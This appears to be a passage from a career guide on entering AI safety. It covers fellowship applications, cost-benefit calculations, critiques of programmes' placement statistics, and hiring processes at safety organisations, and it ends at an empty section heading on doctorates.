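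This applicant had no machine learning on their CV and scored 435 out of 600 on a new coding test, apparently near the bottom of the range. They had research experience in maths and automated planning, including a published paper. They thought they got the interview because of one essay, in which they named the models they would use and explained how early results would change the plan. They advise others to apply to three to five streams and spend about 24 hours in total, most of it only after passing the first stage. Astra and OpenAI's fellowship had both rejected them before MATS.

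Another applicant spent about 60 hours on seven programmes in the 2025–26 season. The applicant spent 22 hours on MATS and was rejected despite a perfect score on the older coding test, thenspent about 17 hours on Astra and accepted an offer there. The ERA application took three and a half hours and also led to an offer. The applicant could reuse a lot of material, because many programmes ask similar questions and Astra accepted the coding score and references already sent to MATS.

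The same applicant nearly missed out on SPAR, the part-time programme, after an email said that every project had rejected them. Two mentors who had interviewed them got in touch, surprised that they weren't on the programme, and the applicant sorted it out with the organisers. If an automatic rejection arrives after a mentor has been enthusiastic, it is worth sending a short, polite question.

Both applicants had done research before and both eventually got an offer, so their stories probably make the process look easier than it is. But they show that two programmes can judge the same person very differently in the same season, and that an applicant's own impression isn't reliable. For example, the second applicant felt terrible after the interview that led to the Astra offer.

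### Is an application worth the time?

Pivotal doesn't want low acceptance rates to put off good candidates, so it offers a simple calculator. The calculator treats an application as a bet:

expected value = chance of a place × (stipend and benefits + other value − income given up) + £10 − hours × value of an hour

"Other value" includes the fellowship's career benefits and the good the applicant expects to do as a result. The £10 is the estimated value of what people learn by applying. Pivotal estimated its base acceptance rate at about 3.5% for the calculator and now says it typically accepts around 3% of applicants.

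The main form now takes under an hour and each mentor's section takes 15 to 30 minutes, so two hours is enough to apply to two mentors. Ines values an hour of her time at £50, while a student who would otherwise work part-time over the summer values one at £15. If she took the fellowship, Ines would also give up nine weeks of her £75,000 salary.

| | Student | Ines |
|---|---|---|
| Stipend and benefits | £7,500 | £7,500 |
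| Other value | £8,000 | £10,000 |
| Income given up | £3,000 | £13,000 |
| Gain from getting a place | £12,500 | £4,500 |
| Cost of two hours | £30 | £100 |
| **Expected value at 3.5%** | **£418** | **£68** |
| Chance needed to break even | 0.16% | 2% |

The student should apply even as a long shot. Ines's case is much closer, and it depends on her £10,000 figure for the other value, which is mostly a guess. If she lowers it to £7,000, the result falls to −£38. At £5,000 she would be worse off with a place than without one, so she shouldn't apply however good her chances are. So it makes sense to ask first whether you would accept an offer.

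Using the base rate as an applicant's own chance is also a weak assumption, because hardly anyone's chance is close to it. If a tenth of applicants have a 30% chance each, the others must have about 0.6% each for the average to be 3.5%. Ines's application is worth £1,260 if she is in the first group and −£65 if she is in the second. Pivotal says an applicant's chance is the hardest input to estimate and suggests comparison with past fellows. How far the applicant got in earlier applications is probably better evidence.

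One reader objected that the calculator assumes applicants would otherwise spend the time relaxing. He was already sending as many applications as he had the energy for, so each new one replaced another that might have had better odds. Pivotal replied that applicants can account for this by putting a higher value on their time, which works if they remember to do it.

The calculator also treats each fellowship as the applicant's best option, although nobody can accept two full-time places at once. If Ines has a 30% chance of an equally good offer elsewhere, her expected value falls from £68 to £20. The calculator counts only the time for the initial application, but people on Pivotal's shortlist also record a short video interview, complete a task for the mentor and have a personal interview. Leaving out this extra time matters less than it seems, because anyone who gets that far has a much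 better chance than 3.5%.

Finally, the calculator counts every pound equally, but losing £5,000 could leave one person unable to pay the rent and only annoy someone with savings. The calculator is best used to catch obvious mistakes, such as a student deciding not to apply because the acceptance rate is low.

### How many programmes to apply to

Applying to more programmes has diminishing returns. Suppose someone has a 10% chance at each one. If the results were independent, five applications would give a 41% chance of at least one offer, and ten would give 65%. But the results are correlated, because all the programmes see much the same CV and references. Suppose instead that the application is equally likely to have a 20% chance at every programme or no chance at any, which still averages 10%. Five applications then give a 34% chance of an offer, and ten give 45%. The second five add only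 11 percentage points, and they use up time that could go into improving the applicant's work.

Applying to four to six programmes is sensible for most people, including one or two that are easier to get into, such as the part-time programmes. People who can't list four they would attend should apply to fewer. Within MATS, three to five streams is probably enough, since MATS reports that selection criteria differ between streams and each requires its own essays.

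Preparing for several deadlines at once also helps. In 2026, applications for Pivotal, OpenAI and Astra's strategy stream all closed on 3 May, followed by MATS on 7 June and ARENA on 12 July. For programmes starting in January 2027, MATS closed on 6 September and LASR on 20 September. If next year is similar, someone who starts in December has about five months before the May deadlines to finish a project and find two people who can describe their work. MATS now runs three cohorts a year, so missing one deadline means waiting a few months at most. Experienced people can also consider the MATS Residency, which MATS says takes up to 30 people a year in three intakes.

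Ines, who lives in London and can work in the UK, had planned to apply to only one fellowship. She now plans to apply to MATS, Anthropic Fellows, LASR and the empirical side of Astra, and sets aside 60 hours for the applications. She leaves out ARENA because she already has most of the skills it teaches, and Pivotal because the gain is small for someone with her salary. She writes the MATS application first and adapts it for the others.

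### After a rejection

Almost every programme tells rejected applicants to try again, even those who would do better in a different kind of role. This advice helps only those who know why they were rejected. Some programmes give a hint in their rejection letters. SPAR has a separate letter for people in its top 10%, and MATS sends different letters at different stages. One person who reached the last stage at MATS received long comments on their work test, though a language model had written much of the feedback.

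Without such comments, the stage at which an applicant was rejected is the best clue to the reason. MATS rejected only about a tenth of applicants at stage 1, so anyone rejected there has a strong reason to ask someone in the field to read their form. A rejection at stage 2 suggests that the application showed too little relevant research or technical skill. Another project close to the chosen streams will usually help more than better essays. At stage 3, about five in six people get no offer. They can reapply to different streams with one new piece of work, and ask any mentor who interviewed them what would have changed the decision.

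People on a waiting list should reply at once, say how quickly they could start, and keep their other applications going. Almost half of the rejection letters in one collection mention BlueDot, but people who have already taken its courses can ignore that part.

Ines decides how she will respond to each result before any arrive. If MATS rejects her at stage 2, she will extend her evaluation to a second monitoring problem before the next deadline. If a stream rejects her after an interview, she will reapply to different streams and change little else. If all four programmes reject her before an interview, she will stop applying for fellowships for six months and spend the time applying for engineering jobs, where her four years of experience count for more.

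## Do fellowships lead to jobs?

Ines, the hypothetical engineer who is applying to four fellowships, would give up three to five months' salary for any of them, so she wants to know whether fellows get jobs afterwards. Most programmes publish encouraging figures, but a programme that accepts very able people will have successful alumni even if it teaches them nothing. Ines therefore has to separate placement (how many fellows later work in AI safety) from effect (how many do so because of the fellowship).

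### What the programmes report

Most of the figures appear in adverts for new applicants. Talos, the European policy fellowship, gives its figure in a donation appeal, Talos Network's *Support Talos AI Policy Placements*. BlueDot's is one of several that Laura Thomas-Walters (2026), an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety, criticises in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*

| Programme | Reported outcome | People behind the figure |
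|---|---|---|
| MATS | About 80% of alumni work directly in AI safety or security | 446 fellows in four years, but no count of those traced |
| Anthropic Fellows | Over 40% received a full-time offer from Anthropic | Not given |
| LASR Labs | 90% of alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security | Not given |
| Talos Network | 70% of alumni moved into roles contributing to AI policy and safety | 58 of 83 |
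| BlueDot | 25% of graduates get "impactful roles" within six months | Not given |
| ARENA, autumn 2024 | Four had full-time safety jobs when the programme ended | 33 participants |

These figures can't be used to rank the programmes because each programme counts something different. ARENA counted jobs at the end of the course, when 24 more participants were applying or planning to apply. LASR includes anyone who has "gone on to" such work, however long it took, and mentions alumni who do safety research in a doctorate. Talos also arranges six-month paid placements for its best fellows, and doesn't say whether it counts those placements as moving into a role. BlueDot doesn't define an impactful role.

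ARENA's later report on its sixth course has a similar result. Four participants had confirmed offers of full-time technical safety work within four months, and at least two more were in hiring processes. ARENA describes these as offers to pursue such work "or to continue pursuing" it, so some of the four may have had the job before the course.

Anthropic's figure is the easiest to interpret because it covers only job offers from Anthropic. *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026) reports that the range was 25 to 50% of fellows by June 2026. But the first cohort had only 10 to 15 planned places, so one more offer would have raised its rate by 7 to 10 percentage points. Some of the newer tracks also aren't about safety, so an offer to a fellow in one of them may not be for a safety job.

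Some programmes give no job placement rate. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* has twelve testimonials and a list of 27 alumni at well-known organisations, out of more than 200 fellows. The list places one of them at a research centre in Oxford, but according to her profile on the same page, she now works at Microsoft. A list like this shows that good outcomes are possible, but not how common they are.

### How to read a survey figure

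In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes. It reported that 78% of respondents were doing alignment work, meaning research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. MATS also published the response rate, so readers can work out how far the figure could be wrong.

The 72 people who answered the survey were 46% of the alumni, so there were about 157 alumni. Of the 72, 56 were doing alignment work. The survey doesn't show what the other 85 alumni were doing, so the true share could be anywhere from about 36% (56 of 157), if none of them did alignment work, to about 90% (141 of 157), if all of them did.

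Both extremes are unlikely, but the survey probably overstates the share doing alignment work, because people who have left the field have less reason to respond than people who are grateful for their new careers. If non-respondents were half as likely as respondents to do alignment work, the true share was 57%.

How the 78% is defined matters as much as the response rate, because it combines the 49% who were employed or interning with the 29% who were doing research independently. Independent researchers often live on short grants, and one respondent had come to find that work "incredibly grueling and lonesome". For someone who needs a salary, the 49% is the more relevant figure, though the share among all alumni could be anywhere from 22% to 76%.

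MATS reports that 64% of respondents who got past the first round of interviews for a job and shared the details accepted an offer. Only 54% of respondents had got past a first round. If those who shared details were typical of that group, about 35% of all respondents accepted an offer after such interviews.

Of 36 people followed up from a MATS extension in spring 2024, 61% were working full-time on AI safety within five months and another 22% were doing some safety-related work, according to MATS. A programme could truthfully report 61% for this group by counting only full-time safety work, or 83% by counting any safety-related work. The 80% in MATS's advert might use either definition.

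The latest MATS survey is less useful than the one from 2024. In the third quarter of 2025, 123 alumni answered it, a little over a quarter of the 446 fellows that MATS counted a few months later. According to an analysis on MATS's selection site, which covers 106 of them, the sample leans heavily towards engaged and successful alumni. The analysis includes a table which implies that 95% were at an AI safety organisation and 81% at a frontier company. Most of these people can't have had two employers, so the categories must overlap or measure something other than a current job. The written conclusions give a much lower range for safety organisations, 50% to "80%+". No definitions are given, so it is better to ignore these percentages.

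In the same survey, alumni most often said that research or technical skill had helped them (32 mentions), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from their mentor (21). According to the survey's written conclusions, people named skills less often than connections and credentials, but this is true only if the other categories are added together. Alumni evidently value both, and the counts are too close to tell which matters more.

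### How many people do a second fellowship

Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* uses the profiles of 647 people who had done one of nine fellowships, so its data doesn't depend on who answers a survey. It also shows how often one fellowship leads to another.

| Fellowship | People | Did another one before | Did another one after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI (AI governance research) | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
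| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| Apart Research | 52 | 11.5% | 17.3% |
| All nine | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |

The gap between MATS and ERA is too large to be chance, but it has several possible explanations. ERA may take people earlier in their careers, who need more preparation. Its fellows may also have more trouble finding jobs, or MATS fellows may stay on for the MATS extension when they want more time. Clay suspects ERA works as a feeder for other programmes. Thirteen people had done both ERA and GovAI, and six both ERA and MATS.

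The figures for later fellowships are probably somewhat low, since the dataset includes people who were still on their fellowship and hadn't had time to do another. Anyone budgeting for a career change should allow for a second fellowship. That isn't necessarily a bad result, because some people need six months of paid, supervised work and others need three. But it postpones the job, and the fellow has to compete for a place again.

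Clay also estimated how many fellows stayed in AI safety. He did this quickly, using AI tools and his own judgement of what counted, and asks readers to treat the results as rough. His estimate that about 30 of the 647 worked at frontier companies outside the safety teams is rough for the same reasons.

### Why placement can overstate the effect

Thomas-Walters's audit covered the results published by 17 programmes, including all those in the first table. She used AI to search for the figures and checked each one against the live page. No programme had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group. Two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, two published caveats beside their main figure, and one gave a full cost per outcome. None had chosen its measure of success before a cohort began.

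Thomas-Walters argues that a placement adds someone to the field only if the fellow would not have entered it without the programme and the employer would not have filled the job with someone equally good.

Suppose 100 people complete a fellowship and 80 of them get safety jobs. If 60 would have got such jobs anyway, the fellowship made the difference for 20. If employers could have filled 15 of those 20 jobs with equally good people, the field gains five researchers. The programme could truthfully advertise an 80% placement rate even if it added nobody to the field.

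Many fellows may well have found jobs in AI safety without a fellowship. People apply because they already want to work in the field, and the programmes choose the most promising applicants. Thomas-Walters also points to the 30% of respondents to the 2024 MATS survey who said they would have taken part without a stipend. She reasons that people this motivated are the most likely to have found another way into the field. That is plausible, but their answer could also mean that they thought the programme was very valuable. Someone may be willing to work unpaid for a good mentor because they can't find one elsewhere.

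BlueDot has tried to estimate how many people work in AI safety because of its 2022 alignment course. It accepted 342 people and traced them through their online profiles and a survey in January 2024. By then 123 worked roughly full-time on AI safety, up from 18 when the course began. Of the 105 who had made the change, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted to work in the field. The other 20 had not, and BlueDot believes that most of them would not be in AI safety without the course. By this estimate, the placement rate was 36%, but the course caused the move for no more than 6% of participants, though it may also have sped up the other 85.

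Several programmes can also count the same person as a success. Adam Kaufman, a researcher at Redwood Research, joined a student AI safety group at Harvard and met Redwood's Buck Shlegeris at one of its retreats. He then did MATS at Redwood and stayed on. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, he says that the student group, one conversation with Shlegeris and the chance to intern at Redwood all probably helped him get there. The group and MATS could each count him. In Clay's data, more than a fifth of people had done at least two fellowships, so adding up the programmes' placements would count many of them twice.

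The same article reports a 2023 survey by Coefficient Giving, which funds many of these programmes. The funder asked 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, for the four biggest influences on their careers. A quarter named a university group and a fifth named 80,000 Hours, but only six people (2%) named MATS. This doesn't show that MATS had little effect, because the survey mostly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, when MATS was just starting, and the funder chose respondents ad hoc. Still, the results suggest that for many people the decisive step came well before any fellowship.

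Less is known about whom employers would have hired instead. A commenter on *A Complete Overview of Our AI Safety Talent Pipelines* thinks that if organisations get 300 to 500 applicants per post, many similarly capable candidates miss out, and some eventually leave for other fields. If so, a junior researcher who gets a job often takes it from someone equally good. This is less likely in posts that employers struggle to fill, such as research manager or security specialist. When one candidate does displace another, the runner-up may take a different safety job, in which case the field still gains someone.

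When MATS was accepting about 15% of applicants, Kidd wrote that many of those it rejected were very proficient researchers or engineers who couldn't find better options. This supports the view that fellowships help the people they accept, because good people seem to struggle to progress without a place. It also suggests that employers have plenty of able juniors to choose from, so fellowships may help the field less than they help the fellows.

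### An outside estimate for AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp, a part-time online programme, is the only programme in the audit that commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. The assessors, Holton and Yagudin of Arb Research, wanted to know how many participants became safety researchers because of the camp.

Of 101 people checked from three earlier camps, 21 had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp but had published something since, not counting the camp project. Thirteen of them already had research experience in AI or a related field, so they might well have moved into safety anyway. Excluding them leaves eight people, or 7.9% of the 101.

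Of the 24 people who replied to a survey of the camp's past participants, 17 (71%) worked on AI safety or had a side project in it, but only four (17%) thought the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. Another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. If the camp was pivotal for none of the people who didn't reply, the share for whom it was pivotal falls to four out of 249, or 1.6%.

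Holton and Yagudin estimated 5 to 10%, with 70% confidence. They put the cost per new researcher at roughly $12,000 to $30,000, ranging from $6,000 in the optimistic case to $60,000 in the pessimistic one. Holton had expected to find almost nobody whose path had really changed, but found several clear examples.

The estimate is useful but far from precise, since eight cases among 101 people give a 95% interval of about 4 to 15% from chance alone. The study had no comparison group, so the researchers had to judge from each career whether the camp had changed it. Removing everyone with research experience probably excluded some real conversions, such as a machine learning researcher who moved to safety because of the camp. Counting publications also misses engineers. Both of Arb's directors are alumni of the camp, and the camp's organisers commented on the report before publication.

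The 5 to 10% figure doesn't apply to MATS or Anthropic Fellows, which are full-time, much more selective and closer to employers. A full-time fellowship could have a larger effect because it offers more supervision, or a smaller one because its fellows were already nearly employable. But the gap between 71% and 5 to 10% is a warning that a placement rate can be much higher than a fellowship's effect on whether people get jobs.

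### Comparing applicants on either side of the cutoff

Thomas-Walters proposes a cheap way to measure the effect of more selective programmes. A programme that scores its applicants and accepts those above a cutoff will reject some people who are almost as good as the weakest ones it accepts. If those weakest accepted applicants then do much better than the people who just missed the cutoff, the programme is probably the reason. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design, and researchers have used it to study early-career grants and startup accelerators.

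For a past cohort, the study would go like this:

1. Choose the outcome before looking at any results. Thomas-Walters suggests full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the decision, with publications as a secondary measure.
2. Take the application scores and find the people just above and just below the cutoff.
3. Look up what they are all doing now, mostly from LinkedIn and conference papers. Past applicants didn't give their scores for this purpose, so the programme needs fresh consent or a documented legal basis.
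4. Estimate how the outcome rises with the score on each side of the cutoff, and measure the jump between the two lines at the cutoff itself.

Suppose a fellowship accepts applicants who score at least 70 points, and 62% of those who scored 70 to 74 work in AI safety 18 months later, compared with 44% of those who scored 65 to 69. Some of this gap of 18 percentage points exists because the accepted applicants were slightly better to begin with. If each extra point on the application goes with a one percentage point higher chance of working in AI safety, and the groups' average scores differ by five points, that accounts for five percentage points of the gap. The other 13 are the estimated effect of the fellowship.

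The main practical problem is that cohorts are small. With 60 people on each side, the 95% interval for the 18-point gap would run from about 0 to 36 points. With 15 on each side, about the size of a LASR cohort, it would run from −17 to 53. Both intervals are too narrow, because adjusting for the scores adds uncertainty. Pooling 600 people on each side across many programmes would narrow the interval to about 12 to 24 points, but nobody could tell which programme had produced the effect. A small study that found nothing clear would be only weak evidence that fellowships don't work, though some readers would surely take it as proof.

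Many applicants below the cutoff will do another fellowship, as Ines would if LASR accepted her after MATS turned her down. The study would then measure the benefit of MATS over the next best programme rather than over no fellowship. MATS also has no single cutoff, because mentors choose their own fellows, so the closest comparison group would be the people on its waiting list.

A commenter who has rated hundreds of candidates for ML4Good, which runs short AI safety courses, raised a more basic objection. In the commenter's experience, the top three of 15 participants often have more impact than the other twelve combined, and a comparison at the cutoff wouldn't measure a fellowship's effect on those three. Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without a fellowship, so the effect on whether people enter the field could be greatest near the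 cutoff. Her design can't show which of them is right. A fellowship might have little effect on whether a brilliant applicant gets a job but a large effect on what they work on.

A programme could also run the study privately and publish it only if the results made the programme look good. People in the discussion suggested registering the method publicly beforehand and having someone record the outcomes without knowing who had been accepted.

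The audit has already led to some improvement. Soon afterwards, ML4Good published an impact assessment that included a response rate, a cost per outcome and an attempt to account for alumni who didn't respond. ML4Good chose its measures after the courses had run but before surveying alumni. The assessment had no comparison group, but ML4Good aims to add one for its next cohort.

### How MATS responds

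Kidd replied in the discussion of the audit that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety careers as quickly as possible, and not only to place people who would never have got there. He also argued that fellows would go somewhere better if they could, because MATS pays less and is less prestigious than a job at an organisation such as METR or UK AISI.

The point about speed is a good one. Starting useful work a year earlier matters even if the fellow would have got the job eventually, and it matters more to someone like Ines, who expects AI to take over research soon. The argument that fellows had nowhere better to go is weaker, because they lacked a better offer when MATS accepted them but might have had one three months later.

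MATS has little published evidence on whether it gets people into jobs sooner. Kidd cited the 2024 survey, in which 10% of alumni said the programme had brought forward a publication by more than six months and 14% by one to six months. These answers concern papers and online posts, not jobs. Thomas-Walters pointed out that focusing on speed makes her study easier, because she can compare how long accepted and rejected applicants took to start their first safety job.

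Others in the discussion wanted stronger evidence than her design could provide, and suggested choosing some fellows by lottery from the best applicants. Kidd objected that mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and that MATS can't make them work with anyone else. He added that good mentors are rarer than good fellows, so a worse match would waste mentors' time. He also thinks there may be only a few years left before AI matches human abilities, and a trial would take 6 to 18 months to produce results.

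These are serious objections to a lottery. But MATS's own data suggests that ranking its best applicants precisely is largely guesswork, so choosing among them at random might do less harm than Kidd fears. The objections don't apply to Thomas-Walters's proposal because, as she replied, looking up past applicants doesn't require any mentor to take a fellow they didn't choose.

Kidd also argues that some of the most important results aren't placements. The founder of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, says the organisation wouldn't exist without MATS. Founding an organisation creates new jobs rather than filling one that an equally good candidate could have taken. One such case could outweigh many ordinary placements, though the evidence for this one is the founder's own opinion.

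Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times without publishing the results. He thinks a funder with deep knowledge of the field may judge that impact better than an outside evaluator, though he agreed that a capable independent team would be better than an internal analysis. Because the evaluations are unpublished, applicants can learn from them only that a well-informed funder continued to fund MATS.

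### What an applicant can conclude

An applicant mostly needs to know whether a fellowship would improve their own chances of getting a job. Whether it adds researchers to the field matters more to funders, since an employer could have hired someone else without it. Even a fellowship that taught nothing could help its fellows get jobs, because employers use acceptance to screen candidates and rely on mentors' references. Applicants who care about their impact as well as their salary also have reason to ask who would do the job if they didn't.

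For someone who already has an offer from a fellowship, its placement rate is a rough estimate of their chance of finding work in the field, since they have passed the same selection as the alumni. Their real chance is probably lower than the advertised rate, because alumni who have left the field are harder to trace and some of those counted as working in it don't have jobs. Most published rates also describe people who finished when there were fewer fellows, so the next cohort may face more competition. Someone who hasn't been accepted anywhere can't use the rate this way, because most applicants never get a place.

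Fellowships probably help some people much more than others. They should help most when someone can do the work but has no mentor or reference in the field, and least when an employer would already hire them. A fellowship can even have a negative effect, and one respondent to the 2024 MATS survey thought they might have improved more as an engineer by staying in their machine learning job, where the technical problems were harder.

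Applicants can get better information about their own case by asking the mentor of a particular stream how many fellows they have had, what each was doing a year later, and who was paying them. A mentor who has supervised eight people can answer from memory, including for those who didn't fill in the survey.

Suppose Ines asks one of the MATS mentors on her list what the mentor's last eight fellows are doing now. Four have jobs at safety organisations, two are on the MATS extension, one is doing a safety doctorate and one no longer replies to emails. Ines counts four jobs out of eight, or 50%, but the same result could be advertised as 88% working in AI safety if the extension and the doctorate were included. Eight people are too few for a precise forecast, since the 95% interval for the share who get jobs runs from about 22 to 78%.

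She guesses that she would have a 35% chance of getting a safety job within the same period if she applied directly. If MATS accepts her, that is evidence that employers would want her too, so she should raise this estimate, perhaps to 40 or 45%. That would reduce the fellowship's apparent benefit from 15 percentage points to 5 or 10, which is small and very uncertain. She would still accept the place for the mentor's criticism and a reference, but if METR offered her an engineering job first, she would take the job.

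## Direct applications, doctorates and startups

Direct applications suit people who can already do most of the work. In BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, hiring managers accepted either years of professional experience or a few impressive projects as evidence of that ability. People with neither will usually do better to look for a fellowship, an ordinary engineering job or a doctorate first. Another option is to join a startup or found one, though founding one takes much more.

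### From the form to the offer

A direct application usually takes two or three months. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) say Google DeepMind's safety team needs at least a couple of months. Apollo Research's *We're hiring* gives a target of three months from application to first day. The table also draws on METR's *Careers* and Epoch AI's *Our Hiring Process*. METR often uses only some of its hiring stages.

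| Employer | First screen | Work test | Interviews | Last stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's safety team | CV and a two-paragraph note | None listed | One short, then about four more | Interviews to match people with teams |
| Apollo Research | CV and short questions, then a 30-minute call | 2–2.5 hours at home | Usually three, an hour each | An hour with the leadership |
| METR | Coding screen | One or more at home, paid | Technical and behavioural | Paid trial of about two days, in person |
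| Epoch AI | Anonymised answers, then CV | 20 minutes to a few hours | With one to three staff | Paid assessment of 5–10 hours |

Someone who reaches the end at Apollo spends 6.5 to 7 hours on calls, tests and interviews, not counting preparation.

Farquhar and Shah ask applicants to write one paragraph on the form about why they would fit the team and another about why they want to join it, both in "simple blunt language". They find it especially hard to tell from a CV whether someone cares about extreme risks, so people who haven't worked in AI safety need to explain why they are moving into it. Ines can take her second paragraph from the half page of views she wrote before choosing where to apply. Anthropic's *Shape how AI meets the world* recommends putting independent research, a thoughtful blog post or an open-source contribution at the top of the CV. It also recommends that engineers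 apply as engineers, because they do better in those interviews and will still do research.

Before a work test, applicants should check whether they may use AI. Farquhar and Shah allow coding agents in every engineering interview and expect most candidates who refuse to use them to fail. Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025) bans AI from take-home tests and live interviews unless the instructions allow it.

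*Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, by Hume, describes a test where Anthropic does let candidates use AI. Over 1,000 candidates for performance engineering, the job of making models run faster, have tried to speed up a program within a time limit. Claude Opus 4 beat nearly all of their four-hour results. Hume made the task harder, and shortened it to two hours because finding a free four-hour slot had delayed hiring by weeks. Claude Opus 4.5 then matched the best human score, so Hume switched to puzzles with a tiny, unusual set of instructions. Anthropic has since released several stronger models, which may have made this version obsolete too.

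People could still help Opus 4.5 by telling it that a better score was possible. It had stopped early at an apparent hardware limit, and found a way round it only after Hume told it this. Anthropic has published the original test, so Ines can give it to an agent and practise noticing when the agent stops too soon. Tests like this also help people with little on their CVs. Several of the team's best engineers came straight from an undergraduate degree.

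Interviews vary too. Farquhar and Shah don't use leetcode, the algorithm puzzles common in software interviews. Harvard FAS Career Services' *How to Get and Ace Interviews at OpenAI* (2025) warns that OpenAI's general coding questions are very hard and recommends scheduling them late in a job search. It also advises candidates to use the recruiter's two-sentence description of each technical interview to decide what to study. For behavioural interviews, Ines can prepare four or five true stories about decisions she made, including one that went badly.

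A work trial tests whether someone can decide what matters in an unfamiliar job. On the first morning, it helps to write down what you plan to do and what you will leave out, and ask whether the plan makes sense. Some organisations told MATS that they would like four-week trials, which would let them assess four to five times as many people as longer programmes do. A four-week trial would use up most of a year's holiday for someone with a job.

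None of the four employers lists reference checks as a hiring stage, but employers in the field rely on references heavily. The people MATS interviewed wanted to hear about research taste, speed, communication and independence. Ines can send her referees this list and remind them of a project that shows each quality.

Rejected applicants often are not told why. Apollo Research gives no feedback on CVs or screening calls and asks people to wait six months before reapplying. Anthropic gives no feedback on CVs or interviews and asks people to wait twelve months. Both accept an earlier application if something important has changed. Because of the twelve-month wait, it is worth finishing a good project before applying to Anthropic, even if that takes another month.

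### When experience in another field counts for little

Direct applications can go badly even for experienced professionals. Interviews in 2026 included 18 who were trying to enter AI safety, along with seven organisation leaders and talent practitioners. The 18 had worked for an average of 15 years in fields such as technology, law, government and healthcare. One went through eight stages in eight months, including eight hours of work tests and a work trial, for a job managing a small team. Another reached the final interview after weeks of tests and found that the interviewer wasn't familiar with their earlier submission.

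Employers also struggle to assess applications. One organisation received 670 for one special-projects post. Reading them all would take one person 56 hours at five minutes each. One interviewee reported a reading time of 30 seconds each, which would cut the total to under six hours, but someone reading that fast will miss anything unfamiliar. Some applicants use AI to write their applications, and others submit CVs that match the advert too closely to be true. A recruiter described calling applicants who couldn't discuss the experience on their CVs.

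A genuine CV can also be misleading. One organisation found that candidates with impressive operations experience did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well by setting priorities, being thorough and using independent judgement. This partly explains why employers would rather leave a post empty than risk a bad hire. But one hiring manager saw at least 20 people per round who looked qualified to advance, so a lack of good applicants can't fully explain the empty posts.

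Three organisations said they struggled to judge credentials from other fields, and nine candidates didn't know what employers were looking for. Five people on the hiring side described questions about values that mostly measured familiarity with the AI safety community, such as which events someone had attended. One candidate with ten years in product development was told to prove their initiative by building something, but nobody could say what would count. Several people told someone with over 20 years in public health that former government employees were too rule-bound for AI work.

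Most of the professionals came to the interviews through an earlier article about hiring problems, so people with bad experiences were probably more likely to take part. The analysis also mixes those who had found work with those still looking. It therefore can't be used to estimate the odds of success. But seven of the professionals had reached a point where they could no longer justify the effort, which is a reason to set a limit in advance.

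Volunteering doesn't always lead to paid work. *Experience of a generalist transitioning into AI safety* (2026) describes a freelance web developer who spent six months redesigning sites for two organisations as a volunteer. People at a conference told the developer that the field needed these skills, but no paid contract had followed. A hiring manager replied that candidates should demonstrate success at the job they want. The developer had arguably done that already, and may instead have needed an employer with money for web design. Before volunteering, it is worth asking whether the organisation has a budget for the same work and who would decide to spend it.

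### How an engineer can restate past work

A safety team may know nothing about payment systems, but it can judge a decision, the reason for it and how the engineer checked the result. Suppose Ines works on fraud detection. She could change three lines of her CV like this:

| Old version | New version |
|---|---|
| Led modernisation of the fraud platform, delivering 40% efficiency gains | Rewrote the service that scores 2 million card payments a day. Ran a month of old payments through both versions first and traced the differences to a rounding bug |
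| Owned alert quality across stakeholders | Halved false alarms without missing more fraud, so reviewers could read every alert. Fraudsters adapted within two months, so I now test each change against their latest methods |
| Mentored junior engineers | Reviewed code for three junior engineers. Blocked a release after finding that one change passed its tests only by skipping the hard cases |

The second line is especially useful for a team that monitors AI agents, because the team also has to limit false alarms while catching behaviour designed to avoid detection. Ines could also add the size of the codebase.

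She shouldn't rename fraud detection "AI control", because recruiters have learned to distrust CVs that fit too well. It's safer to include only what she could discuss for ten minutes without notes. Her monitoring project goes at the top, with a link, and her job history shows that she can do similar work on a larger scale.

### Taking an ordinary engineering job first

Someone with less experience than Ines could take an ordinary software job and apply to safety teams later. 80,000 Hours recommended this in 2023, preferably at a large technology company or a promising startup, and said the best way to become a good machine learning engineer was to get a job as one. Judgement about large systems is still hard to learn alone. This route pays a normal salary and leaves someone with a career if AI safety doesn't work out. Two years at a company with good senior engineers is a reasonable start.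 Ines has already done four, so two more would help her less than a project or a job closer to AI.

An engineering job at a frontier AI company could lead to safety work more directly, because these companies fill most of their production safety jobs from their own engineering staff. Applicants don't always need machine learning experience. About half of Anthropic's technical staff had none before they joined. Engineers there are authors on all its papers, often first authors. Whether to work at such a company is a separate ethical question.

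The transfer may never happen. A product team may not want to lose a good engineer, the safety team may have no vacancy, and after two years the engineer may have stopped trying. In the discussion of *AI safety undervalues founders*, an essay by Ryan Kidd of MATS, someone who had helped with recruitment workshops from 2018 to 2020 described the participant whose mind they had most obviously changed. That participant decided to work on AI safety, but a few months later left a job outside machine learning to make models more capable at OpenAI, where they still work.

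One story doesn't show how often engineers move to safety teams, and companies don't publish how many do. Before accepting an offer, a candidate can ask how many people made that move in the past year and how long new staff must wait before applying for a transfer. If nobody moved, the candidate should judge the job as if they never will, even if the company says it's possible. It also helps to set a date, perhaps 18 months after starting, for applying elsewhere if a transfer still looks unlikely.

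### Doctorates

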